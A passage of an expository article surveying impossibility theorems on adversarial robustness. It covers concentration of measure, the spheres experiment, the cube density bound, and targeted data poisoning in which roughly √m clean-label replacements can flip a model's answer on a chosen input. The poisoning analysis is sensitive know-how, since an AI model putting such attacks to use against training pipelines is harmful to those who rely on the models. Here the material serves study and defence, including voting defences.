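# Arguments that large models trained on heterogeneous data cannot be both accurate and robust

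## What accuracy, robustness and an attacker mean here

A machine-learning model is robust to the extent that it keeps giving correct answers when someone tries to make it fail. Since 2018 researchers have published several theorems that limit how robust a model can be, and some have concluded more broadly that a large model trained on data from many different people cannot be both accurate and robust. Their arguments draw on two separate bodies of mathematics, each concerning a different attacker.

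One kind of attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. For example, a few changes to the picture of a stop sign can make a car's vision system take it for a speed limit sign. Another kind alters the training data. Large models learn from text and images that millions of people have put online, and anyone who can post there can supply examples chosen to damage or steer the model. A *poisoner* is a contributor who supplies such examples, where a *contributor* is any person or account whose data enter the training set.

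Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They use *evasion* for changes to the inputs of a deployed model and *poisoning* for attacks during training. An evader needs control over inputs, or at least the ability to send queries and read the answers, while a data poisoner needs control over part of the training set. By their account, only backdoor attacks need control over both, because the attacker plants a pattern, such as a small yellow square, in some training examples and later shows the finished model an input with the same pattern. A claim about robustness has a definite meaning only under a stated *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker can change, by how much, and what counts as success.

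A limit on robustness to evasion does not imply a limit on robustness to poisoning unless someone proves a connection between them. A classifier whose answer never changes when a few pixels change may still have learned from false labels that stop signs are speed limit signs, and it will then misclassify them consistently. A team could also check every training example by hand and still end up with a model that can be fooled by changing a few pixels.

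*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) derives limits on robustness to both evasion and poisoning from one fact about high-dimensional geometry, but needs a separate theorem for each. The evasion theorem applies the fact to the space of inputs. The poisoning theorem applies it to a much bigger space, in which each point is a whole training set of m examples and the distance between two points is the number of examples that differ. It shows that an attacker who has seen the entire training set can raise the chance of failure on a chosen test input from a small value to nearly 1 by replacing roughly √m examples with other, correctly labelled ones. With a million examples, √m is 1,000, or 0.1 per cent of the data (the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the true count may be higher). The poisoning proof assumes that the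 training examples are independent draws from one distribution, which is an awkward assumption for data from people who disagree. The evasion theorem does not need this assumption.

Theoretical work on poisoning is older than theoretical work on evasion. In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what a learning algorithm can do when an adversary writes some of its examples, and he suspected that learning tolerates only very low error rates. Kearns and Li proved this in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Attacks on worm detectors and spam filters followed in the 2000s, and since 2022 researchers have extended the argument to large models, arguing that a poisoner can exploit disagreement among honest contributors. The theory of evasion began after Szegedy and colleagues found pairs of images that looked identical to people but that neural networks labelled differently.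 Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, credit them with the surge of interest in the subject. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, suggested that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces was responsible. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, describe this as the first attempt at such an explanation. More general theorems soon followed.

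### Models, dimensions and distances

A *classifier* is a function that takes an input, such as a picture, and returns one label from a fixed list. A language model is also a classifier. Its input is the text so far, and its label is the next word or piece of a word. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

The *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The *loss* is a score of how wrong the model's answers are, and training searches for parameter values that make it small on the training examples. The *gradient* guides this search. It is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. If a model has parameters a and b and the gradient is (3, −1), then raising a by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03, and raising b by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01. So a training step lowers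 a and raises b. An evader can use the gradient with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

Both lines of theory depend on high dimension, but one concerns the dimension of the input and the other the dimension of the model. Theorems about evasion depend on the input dimension, n, because the attacker alters the input. This is how many numbers make up one input, which is 784 for a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels and 150,528 for a colour picture of 224 by 224. Theorems about poisoning a large model depend on its number of parameters, d, because each contributor's data affect the model through a gradient with d entries. For a very large language model, d can be a trillion. Making a model larger does not change n, so an evasion theorem alone does not show that bigger models are easier to attack.

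The attacker's allowance needs a unit. The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change to an input that the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm or distance. Take an input of three numbers and add (3, −4, 0) to it:

- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line length, √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number, here 4.
- The Hamming distance is the count of entries that differ, here 2.

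Different distance measures can rank the same two changes in opposite order. On a 784-pixel picture where 0 is black and 1 is white, lightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, an ℓ2 distance of 2.8 and a Hamming distance of 784. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 under all three. The first change is therefore a tenth the size of the second under ℓ∞ but nearly three times as large under ℓ2. *Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that stay correctly classified under every change within the budget, so it means little unless the distance measure is stated. One can also measure the average distance to the nearest error without fixing a budget, as Gilmer and colleagues do.

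### Three definitions of an adversarial example

An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, after training, so that the model gets it wrong. Changing the input can also change the right answer, so "wrong" can be defined in more than one way. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions in use. Here, x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, h is the model's label and c is the true label.

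- *Prediction change*: the model's label differs from the one it gave before, h(x′) ≠ h(x).
- *Error region*: the model's label is wrong for the altered input itself, h(x′) ≠ c(x′).
- *Corrupted instance*: the model's label differs from the true label of the original, h(x′) ≠ c(x).

A made-up task shows how much accuracy and robustness can differ. Each picture has 784 black or white pixels, and its true label is "bright" if at least 392 are white. The model has learned a slightly wrong rule and answers "bright" only if at least 400 are white, so it mislabels pictures with 392 to 399 white pixels. The attacker may flip up to 15 pixels.

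| White pixels, before → after | True label | Model's label | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 → 395 | bright → bright | bright → dark | yes | yes | yes |
| 405 → 390 | bright → dark | bright → dark | yes | no | yes |
| 395 → 402 | bright → bright | dark → bright | yes | no | no |
| 390 → 395 | dark → bright | dark → dark | no | yes | no |

When the count drops from 405 to 390, the model responds correctly, but the attack still succeeds under two of the definitions. When the count rises from 395 to 402, the attacker has corrected the model's mistake, but this is also a "prediction change".

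If the model instead has the right threshold, 392, it classifies every picture correctly. The error region is then empty, so under that definition the model has no adversarial examples at any budget. Under the other two definitions it has many. If each pixel is black or white by a fair coin toss, about 72 per cent of pictures lie within 15 flips of the threshold, so the perfect model's robust accuracy is about 28 per cent. Gilmer and colleagues came close to the favourable case in an experiment, training a small network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. After 50 million training points, the network reached an exactly correct boundary and had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, the same design made no errors on 20 million random test points but still had adversarial examples.

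The three definitions agree when the model is right about the original and the small change doesn't change the true label. Both conditions nearly hold for ordinary photographs and tiny changes, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the definitions as almost equivalent in practice. But in text, even a small change such as deleting the word "not" may flip the right answer.

Where the conditions fail, the gap can be large. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1, with inputs drawn uniformly at random. If the true list has 10 bits and the learned list has 100, their formulas give an average of about 50 flips to change the prediction, yet an input that the model misclassifies is never more than 11 flips away. Measuring only prediction changes would make this model look several times more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues recommend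 the error region as the default definition. A theorem that uses it has to assume that the classifier errs somewhere, whereas a theorem about prediction changes can cover perfect classifiers but counts some correct answers as failures.

### What an impossibility theorem rules out

An impossibility theorem proves that, under stated premises about the data and the attacker, no algorithm can do better than a given bound. Kearns and Li's result is a good example because its proof fits in a paragraph. They assume that each training example is false with probability β, and that an adversary who knows the true rule and has unlimited computing power writes the false ones. The learner must cope with any distribution of honest examples. Under a mild condition on the set of possible rules, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below e unless β is below e/(1 + e). For example, guaranteeing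 less than 10 per cent error requires β to be below about 9.1 per cent.

A spam filter illustrates the argument. Its designer has 110 messages labelled "spam" (90 scams, 10 newsletters, 10 invoices) and 110 labelled "legitimate" (90 letters from friends, 10 newsletters, 10 invoices). In one case, newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate, and a poisoner added the 10 invoices to the spam pile and the 10 newsletters to the legitimate pile. In the other, newsletters are legitimate and invoices are spam, and the poisoner added the 10 newsletters to the spam pile and the 10 invoices to the legitimate pile. The data are identical in both cases, so however the filter classifies newsletters and invoices, in at least one case it gets 10 per cent of the genuine spam or 10 per cent of the genuine legitimate mail wrong. The poisoner needs only 20 of the 220 messages to cause this.

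"No algorithm" is literal, so more computing power, more data of the same kind or a cleverer architecture would not help. "Guarantee" makes the theorem narrower than it sounds, because every algorithm fails in some situation, but a given mailbox need not be one of those situations. The theorem also does not apply to a designer who can telephone a few of the senders. The result depends on the attacker too. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that when labels flip at random, many efficient algorithms can still reach arbitrarily high accuracy at any flip rate below one half. When an adversary chooses the corruption, the error essentially cannot be brought below the corruption rate.

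The conclusions "no perfect robustness" and "no useful robustness" get confused. "No perfect robustness" means that some error survives every defence. If 1 per cent of the examples are false, for instance, Kearns and Li's bound rules out a guarantee much below 1 per cent error. But they also prove that a rule chosen to nearly minimise disagreements with a large enough sample will, with high probability, have an error rate below e whenever the share of false examples is under e/4. For a finite set of rules, an error rate just above 4 per cent is therefore within reach, which is useful robustness by most standards, though the search for such a rule may be very slow. "No useful robustness" is a much stronger conclusion and needs a bound close to the one-half error rate of guessing. Their bound reaches one half when a third of the examples are false, since e/(1 + e) is 1/3 when e is 1/2. We can't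 tell which conclusion a theorem supports without putting numbers into it.

Calling a system "not safe" is a judgement about harm, which no bound can establish alone. The same 4 per cent may be fine for sorting holiday pictures but intolerable in a car. The definitions of an adversarial example require only that one exists nearby, and Diochnos and colleagues point out that finding it may be computationally infeasible. Vassilev and colleagues assess risk by how exposed a system is and how severe the outcome would be, and they don't set a tolerable level because it depends on the application. They also observe that nobody has proved today's widely used learning algorithms secure, as cryptographers can for some of their algorithms. This lack of proof does not show that security is impossible. A proof of robustness would not establish safety either, since a classifier that provably withstands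 every change up to some ℓ2 budget could still fail when someone tapes a poster over the sign.

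## How a small set of errors comes to lie near almost every input

Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of its inputs wrong. In two or three dimensions, the errors can all lie in one small region, far from most other inputs. In some high-dimensional spaces, almost every input is close to an error, however the errors are arranged. The simplest example is the surface of a high-dimensional sphere with inputs spread evenly over it.

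### Expanding half a sphere

A sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions consists of all lists of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. We measure distance by the shortest path along the surface, called the geodesic distance. It is never less than the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance, so an attack that moves an input by at most ε in geodesic distance also moves it by at most ε in the other two. The *ε-expansion* of a set consists of every point within geodesic distance ε of the set.

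The classical isoperimetric inequality states that, of all closed surfaces around a given volume, the sphere has the smallest area. Paul Lévy proved a version for sets on the sphere itself. If a set covers at least half the sphere, its ε-expansion is at least as large as that of a half sphere. Scattered or ragged sets have more boundary, so they expand faster. Calculating the size of a half sphere's expansion therefore gives a lower bound for every set that covers at least half the sphere.

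The squares of the n coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1. By symmetry, each square averages 1/n, so the first coordinate, x₁, is typically about 1/√n in size. That is 0.58 when n is 3, but only 0.018 when n is 3,072, the number of values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture. A point lies outside the ε-expansion of the half sphere where x₁ is zero or less only if its x₁ is greater than sin ε, which is about 0.1 for ε = 0.1. Many points in three dimensions have an x₁ that large, but in 3,072 dimensions almost none do, because 0.1 is more than five times the typical size.

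Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use an explicit bound. The ε-expansion of a half sphere covers at least this share of the sphere:

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −3,071 × 0.01/2, or −15.36, so the share left uncovered is at most 0.627 × e^(−15.36), about 1.3 in 10 million. The exact share is roughly 1 in 70 million. With n = 3, the formula gives an upper limit of 62 per cent, which is useless because the half sphere alone leaves only 50 per cent uncovered. The exact share after the step is 45 per cent. A step of 0.1 therefore covers another twentieth of the sphere in three dimensions and almost all of the remaining half in 3,072. The step is also short compared with the straight-line distance between two random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which is usually about 1.41.

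Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*, meaning that a small expansion of any sizeable set covers almost all the probability. If a classifier uses two labels, one of them covers at least half the sphere, so almost every point is within 0.1 of a point with that label. If the other label covers 10 per cent of the sphere, at most 1.3 in a million of the points with that other label are more than 0.1 away from a change of label.

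This holds even for a perfect classifier, so the step need not lead to a mistake in the error-region sense. Shafahi and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind and extend it to non-uniform data that are not too tightly bunched. A proof that actual mistakes are close by has to start from the set of mistakes, which is usually much smaller than half the sphere.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues made that connection with their two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, which have radii of 1 and 1.3. An input is equally likely to come from either sphere. They trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it then made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere.

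The next search for errors used the gradient. It started from a random point, moved it in the direction that raised the loss, rescaled it to its original radius, and repeated these steps up to 1,000 times. The rescaling kept the point on its own sphere, so its true label stayed the same and any wrong answer was a real mistake. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the error found was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The search can miss the nearest error, so the average distance to the nearest error may be below 0.18.

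The search found no errors below 100 dimensions, though some may have existed. At 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at around 0.7.

A distance of 0.18 is short compared with the distances between random points, but not compared with the 0.3 gap between the spheres. If the attacker could leave the sphere, a step of 0.15 would take any inner point to a decision boundary halfway between the spheres. The experiment is striking because the errors lie among legitimate inputs, whose correct labels are not in dispute.

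The accompanying theorem gives an upper limit on the average distance to an error for any model with a given error rate. The average distance reaches this limit when the errors form a *cap*, the piece of a sphere that a flat cut slices off. This follows from a 1977 isoperimetric result by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman.

In high dimension, x₁ approximately follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that holds 1 per cent of the sphere therefore begins 2.33 standard deviations out, at 2.33/√500 = 0.104. A random point has an x₁ near zero, so it is about 0.10 from the edge of the cap. In general the limit is about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above which a share μ of the bell curve lies.

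| Error rate on the inner sphere | Standard deviations | Greatest average distance to an error, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.17 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 0.27 |

Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand. The limit is tighter in higher dimensions. For a larger colour picture, made up of 150,528 numbers, a 1 per cent error rate would limit the average distance to 0.006.

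Gilmer and colleagues checked 60 trained networks, using three architectures, five sizes of training set and four random starts for each combination. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the largest the theorem allows, even though nothing in training requires networks to gather their errors into a cap. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters behaved much like a network with a single hidden layer. The network with the 0.18 distance seems to have fallen a little short of the limit. It made no errors on 10 million inner points, which suggests an error rate below about 3 in 10 million, and for error rates that low the limit is at least 0.22.

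The network with one hidden layer shows how a model can be very accurate and still have errors close to almost every input. Its boundary is an ellipsoid that 500 coefficients describe completely, and it classifies every point correctly if all 500 lie between 0.59 and 1. When trained on only a million points, the network made no test errors, although most of its coefficients lay outside that range (the paper gives both 325 and 394 as the number). A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too high and too low average out. But an attacker can move the point towards directions whose coefficients are all too high or all too low. Gilmer and colleagues also estimate that, in 2,000 dimensions, a model could ignore 62 per cent of the coordinates and still misclassify only about one in 10^14 inputs.

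Training can even introduce errors into a perfect solution. When the one-layer network started with every coefficient in the right range and was trained further, its average loss fell, but adversarial examples had appeared after 1,000 steps. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, and errors this rare barely raise it.

A typical error also lies close to a correctly classified point, because such points cover nearly all of the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on this task, adversarial examples are ordinary errors found by deliberate search, and that a detector cannot recognise them by any distinguishing feature.

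Robustness is still possible, even on the spheres. A classifier that compares the input's length with 1.15 gives the right answer on every point of both spheres. Because it makes no errors, the theorem puts no limit on the distance. The theorem does rule out a classifier that errs on, say, 1 per cent of the inner sphere and keeps those errors far from most inputs. Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that more robustness on this task requires fewer errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, calls the sphere bound "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

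*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the closest training point, fails badly on the outer sphere. Two random outer points are typically 1.3 × √2 = 1.84 apart, while an outer point and an inner point are typically √(1 + 1.69) = 1.64 apart, so the closest training point usually has the wrong label. The same paper builds a robust classifier for the spheres by linking points within a chosen distance of each other, so that the inner points form one large connected group and the outer points remain isolated.

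### From the sphere to other spaces

The cap argument requires knowing which shape expands least, and for many spaces nobody knows this. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that less precise information is enough. They used the *concentration function*, α(b), which is the largest share of the probability that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of it. On the sphere, α(b) is at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)b²/2), the same expression given earlier for the uncovered share.

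Let E be the model's error region, and suppose it holds 1 per cent of the probability. Choose b so that α(b) is below 1 per cent, and let S be the set of all points farther than b from E. If S held at least half the probability, its b-expansion would hold over 99 per cent and would therefore overlap E. But no point of E is within b of S, so S holds less than half, and more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Expanding that set by b again covers over 99 per cent of inputs, all of which lie within 2b of an error.

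The argument uses only the model's error rate and the space's α, so its bound is somewhat loose. On the sphere with n = 500, b has to be about 0.129, so the argument guarantees that 99 per cent of inputs have an error within a distance of 0.26. An exact calculation with spherical caps gives 0.21.

Many spaces concentrate in the same way as the sphere. A *normal Lévy family* is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, whose concentration function is at most k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n) for fixed constants k₁ and k₂. If a classifier on such a space has error rate μ, all but a share γ of inputs lie within this distance of an error:

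√(ln(k₁/μ)/(k₂n)) + √(ln(k₁/γ)/(k₂n))

(The published theorem puts both logarithms under one root, but the proof supports the sum of two. On the 500-dimensional sphere the single root would promise 99 per cent coverage at a distance of 0.18, where the expansion of a 1 per cent cap covers only about 96 per cent.)

The distance to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions, and depends on the error rate only through a logarithm. On the unit sphere with 3,072 dimensions, an error rate of 1 in 10^100 would be too small for any conceivable test to detect, yet half the sphere would still lie within 0.39 of an error.

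Mahloujifar and colleagues list several normal Lévy families besides the sphere, including bell-curve data in n dimensions, the solid cube and ball, the rotations of n-dimensional space, and the orderings of n objects. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies an isoperimetric inequality for the rotations to image networks with random, untrained parameters.

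The most useful case on the list is the *product distribution*, in which the n entries of an input are independent. Distance here is the Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. A lemma by Michel Talagrand shows that all but a share γ of inputs lie within √(n · ln(1/(μγ))) changes of an error. With μ and γ both at 1 per cent, the bound is about 3.03√n. That is 85 changes for an input of 784 entries, or 11 per cent of it, and 1,177 changes for an input of 150,528 entries, or 0.8 per cent. The number of changes grows as √n, so the fraction of the input that changes shrinks as 1/√n, as on the sphere.

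For product distributions, an attacker can also find these nearby errors in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows only as a power of the input size. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives such attacks, which raise the error from 1 to 99 per cent with a number of changes proportional to √n. The paper leaves open whether polynomial-time attacks exist for bell-curve data under ℓ2 distance.

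Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to match, so photographs do not follow a product distribution. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether photographs concentrate in some other way. Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) states that no adversarially robust model exists for concentrated inputs, but then defines the limit on robustness as the best that any *imperfect* classifier can achieve. Under the error-region definition, only the version with "imperfect" follows from the proof.

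### Training sets as points in a space

The entries in Talagrand's lemma can be things other than pixels. In Mahloujifar and colleagues' poisoning theorem, each entry is a whole training example. The lemma applies if the m examples are drawn independently, because the training sets then follow a product distribution.

Fix one test input and a deterministic learning algorithm, which always produces the same model from the same training set. Some training sets lead to a model that gets this input wrong. Call them the bad sets, and let δ be the chance of drawing one when nobody interferes. By the lemma, all but a share γ of training sets are within b replacements of a bad set, where

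b = √(m · ln(1/(δγ)))

The attacker looks at the training set, finds a bad set within b replacements of it, and swaps in the examples that differ. This raises the chance of failure on the chosen input from δ to at least 1 − γ. Every example in the bad set has its correct label, so someone who checks the labels by hand would find nothing wrong.

For m = 1,000,000 training examples and δ = γ = 1 per cent, b is 3,035 replacements, or 0.3 per cent of the data. For a billion examples, b is about 96,000, or 0.01 per cent. The number of replacements rises with the size of the training set, but the fraction falls.

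The same argument works for any undesirable outcome that depends on the training set. If 99 per cent of training sets lead to a model with acceptable overall accuracy, an attacker who can replace 3,035 of a million examples can cut that share to 1 per cent. If the attacker may replace more examples in some training sets than in others, an average of at most 1,517 replacements is enough to make every training set lead to an unacceptable model. The general bound on this average is √(m · ln(1/δ)/2), where m is the number of examples and δ is the share of training sets that lead to an unacceptable model without any attack.

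The theorem assumes a strong attacker, who sees the whole training set, knows the learning algorithm and the test input, and has unlimited time to search. This attacker can also replace examples that honest people wrote, whereas someone posting on the web can usually only add new ones. The theorem also assumes that every honest label follows one true rule, so it doesn't cover an attacker who exploits disagreement among honest contributors.

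A more basic limitation is that δ refers to one test input. If almost every training set leads to the right answer on that input, δ is tiny and the attacker needs more replacements. If every training set does, the theorem gives no attack. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues point out in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) that closely related theorems do not address what fraction of test inputs is vulnerable.

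A defender can use this by making δ extremely small. Suppose the defender splits a million examples into 10,000 groups of 100, trains a model on each group, and lets the models vote. Replacing one example affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. If each model has a 90 per cent chance of being right about a certain input, about 9,000 votes are correct. The attacker has to change about 4,000 of them, so 3,035 replacements are not enough. This doesn't contradict the poisoning theorem, because the chance that the vote goes wrong without an attack is below e^(−3,200), and with δ that small the formula for b gives more than 56,000 replacements. That many would be enough, but this attack needs far fewer. The drawback of the defence is that each model learns from only 100 examples, which is far too few for many tasks.

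Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, used this kind of voting to prove a general theorem. If some rule in a given set of candidates is exactly right, and an algorithm can learn it from enough clean data, then learning remains possible against a targeted poisoner as long as the number of replacements grows more slowly than m. A budget proportional to √m meets this condition, so with enough data the error on most test inputs can still be made as small as one likes. In experiments on real data, however, they found that more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, were often easier to poison than simpler ones, and they suggest that models which fit their training data closely are easier to mislead about a single input.

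Gao and colleagues show that no such general guarantee is possible when the poisoner controls a fixed fraction of the data. Hanneke and colleagues show that if the poisoner replaces a fraction η of the examples, the lowest error that an algorithm can guarantee is η times the *VC dimension* of the candidate rules, up to a constant factor. The VC dimension measures how flexible the rules are, as the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way. Ignoring the constant, if 0.1 per cent of the examples are replaced, the lowest error that can be guaranteed is about 1 per cent when the VC dimension is 10, and 100 per cent when it is 1,000. Large neural networks are far more flexible than that, but the bound describes the worst possible distribution of data, and a network trained on a more favourable one may do much better.

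## How spread out the data must be for adversarial examples to be inevitable

A picture made of n numbers, each between 0 and 1, is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube, not on a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable in the cube too, as long as each class of pictures is spread widely enough over it, which is a very demanding condition.

### The theorem for the cube

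Suppose the classifier labels at most half of the cube "cat". At least one label always meets this condition. The region with other labels then fills at least half of the cube, and the proof requires showing that almost all of the cube lies within a short ℓ2 distance ε of that region.

In a cube, the shape that expands least depends on its volume and on ε, so no single shape can replace the half sphere. Shafahi and colleagues therefore start from bell-curve data. They draw n independent numbers from a standard bell curve and replace each number with the share of the area under the curve to its left. The resulting points spread evenly over the cube. The replacement also shrinks distances, because its steepest slope is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

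Sudakov and Tsirelson showed in 1974 that, for bell-curve data, the set of a given probability that expands least is everything on one side of a flat cut. So if a set holds half the probability, its expansion by a distance t holds at least Φ(t), the share of the bell curve below t standard deviations. In the cube, expanding such a set by ε covers at least Φ(√(2π)·ε). A standard estimate of the bell curve's tail then limits the uncovered share to exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

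A cat picture is safe only if it lies in this uncovered part. The *density bound*, U, is the highest value of the class's probability density, relative to a uniform spread over the cube. The share of cats in any region is at most U times the region's volume. So a random cat picture is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

(The printed theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct in a footnote. The printed version is false for larger budgets, such as ε = 2 in 3,072 dimensions.)

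The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition (the classifier no longer answers "cat"), so it covers perfect classifiers too.

### What the density bound permits

A class that is uniform over the whole cube has U = 1, the smallest possible value. But the classifier labels at most half of the cube "cat", so it can get every cat right only if U is at least 2. The class of all pictures whose average brightness is above 0.5, for example, has U = 2. For ε = 1, the theorem guarantees that at least 98.6 per cent of this class is misclassified or vulnerable. In a 32-by-32 colour picture (n = 3,072), this budget can change every number by 4.6 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

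Suppose a class is uniform over a smaller cube, in which each number covers only a share s of its range. Its density bound U is 1/sⁿ, which is about 10^141 when s = 0.9 and n = 3,072. The bound on adversarial examples is above zero only if the class fills more than the share in the last column.

| ε | Change to each number if spread evenly, in levels of 255 | U must be below | Share of each number's range that the class must fill |
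|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 99.94% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 145 | 99.84% |
| 2 | 9.2 | 3.6 million | 99.5% |
| 10 | 46 | 10^138 | 90.2% |
| 20 | 92 | 10^548 | 66.3% |

At ε = 0.5, the bound is useless unless the class fills over 99.9 per cent of each range. Even at ε = 10, it is useless for a class that fills 90 per cent. That is a large perturbation, since a change of about 16 is enough to replace a random point of this cube with a uniform grey.

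Adding dimensions does not relax the requirement. Let r be the root-mean-square change per number, so that ε = r√n. For large n, the class must fill more than about e^(−πr²) of each range, which is 97 per cent when r is a tenth of the brightness range and 99.97 per cent when r is a hundredth. If U stays fixed while n grows, the theorem implies that ever smaller values of r are enough to reach almost every picture, but the fixed U also becomes a stricter condition. With U = 1,000, the class must fill 99.8 per cent of each range in 3,072 dimensions and 99.995 per cent in 150,528.

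An example with two classes shows that trimming the ranges can make a classifier robust. The numbers in "dark" pictures are independent and uniform between 0 and 0.9, and those in "light" pictures between 0.1 and 1. The classifier labels a picture light if its average is above 0.5. With 3,072 numbers per picture, the averages of dark pictures cluster around 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Raising an average from 0.45 to 0.5 takes an ℓ2 change of at least 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8. At ε = 2, more than 99.8 per cent of pictures in both classes keep their correct label under every allowed change.

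If the numbers instead cover the full range from 0 to 1, and the true label depends on whether their average is above 0.5, the same classifier still labels every picture correctly, but almost every picture is within a distance of 1 from the boundary. Trimming a tenth of each range moves the two classes apart. However, a bound that gives no information does not prove safety, since an attacker with a budget of 10 easily defeats the classifier on the dark and light pictures, where the theorem's bound is empty.

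The trimmed classes are *localized distributions*, meaning that almost all of their probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that real image classes are also localized, so much so that the theorem's bound falls below zero at realistic perturbation budgets.

### Other measures of change

The theorem gives the same formula for ℓ∞ as for ℓ2, but it is much less useful under ℓ∞. An attacker with ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞ can turn every picture grey, so only smaller values of ε are interesting. With U = 2, the formula gives a positive probability only when ε is above about 0.26, or about a quarter of the full brightness range.

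This weakness is unavoidable because the theorem covers all classifiers, including some that are hard to attack. One such classifier checks only whether a single pixel is brighter than 0.5. An ℓ∞ attacker may change every pixel, but changing the others has no effect. With a budget of 0.03, the attacker can cross the boundary from only 3 per cent of the cube on each side, however many pixels there are.

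The ℓ∞ result is stronger when the classifier assigns a class only a small part of the cube. With 1,000 labels, as in the ImageNet photograph collection, at least one label is assigned at most a thousandth of the cube. If a class is spread evenly over exactly that thousandth, U is 1,000. With the exact tail of the bell curve in place of the estimate, the theorem then guarantees that about 23 per cent of the class is vulnerable at ε = 0.03.

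A separate theorem covers sparse attacks, which change a few numbers by any amount. If the attacker may change k of the n numbers, a random point of the class is misclassified or vulnerable with probability at least

1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n)

With U = 2, changing 136 of 3,072 numbers (4.4 per cent) is enough to reach 99 per cent of the class. The fraction of numbers changed shrinks as 1/√n, as in the earlier Hamming-distance bound. But for a class that fills 90 per cent of each range, the bound gives no guarantee until the attacker can change nearly 1,000 numbers.

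Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker statement, that at least one picture in the class is vulnerable. This result depends on the volume of the region where the class can occur and puts no limit on the density inside it. If expanding this region by ε makes it larger than half of the cube, it must overlap a region with another label. A volume of ½ · exp(−πε²) is enough for this to happen. At ε = √n, the condition holds for any cube-shaped class that fills more than about 4 per cent of each range, but √n is the distance between opposite corners of the cube, so a change that large can turn any picture into any other. Shafahi and colleagues warn that even when the bound is not vacuous, the change may not be small.

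### Ways around the theorem

The most direct way around the theorem is for the data to have far fewer degrees of freedom than n. A curved surface inside a solid cube has no volume, so a class that lies on one has an infinite U. Shafahi and colleagues suggest restoring some volume by adding random noise to every pixel before the attack, but the thickened class still has to be spread out enough. Noise of up to 0.1 in either direction turns a single picture into a cube that spans 20 per cent of each pixel's range, so the class would need an enormous variety of pictures before the thickened version approached the 90 per cent in the table.

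A classifier could also answer "don't know" over most of the cube and reserve its labels for regions near familiar pictures. An attacker could then no longer get a cat picture labelled "dog" with a small change, but might still push it into the "don't know" region. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model. It may be harmless in a photo album, but it is dangerous if a car stops recognising stop signs.

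Compressing pictures before classifying them might also help, if the compressed classes have a similar U and the classifier stays accurate. Finally, a nearby adversarial example may take too much computation to find, for instance because the classifier's output is too flat around a picture for the gradient to guide the search.

### Enlarging a picture does not make it more vulnerable

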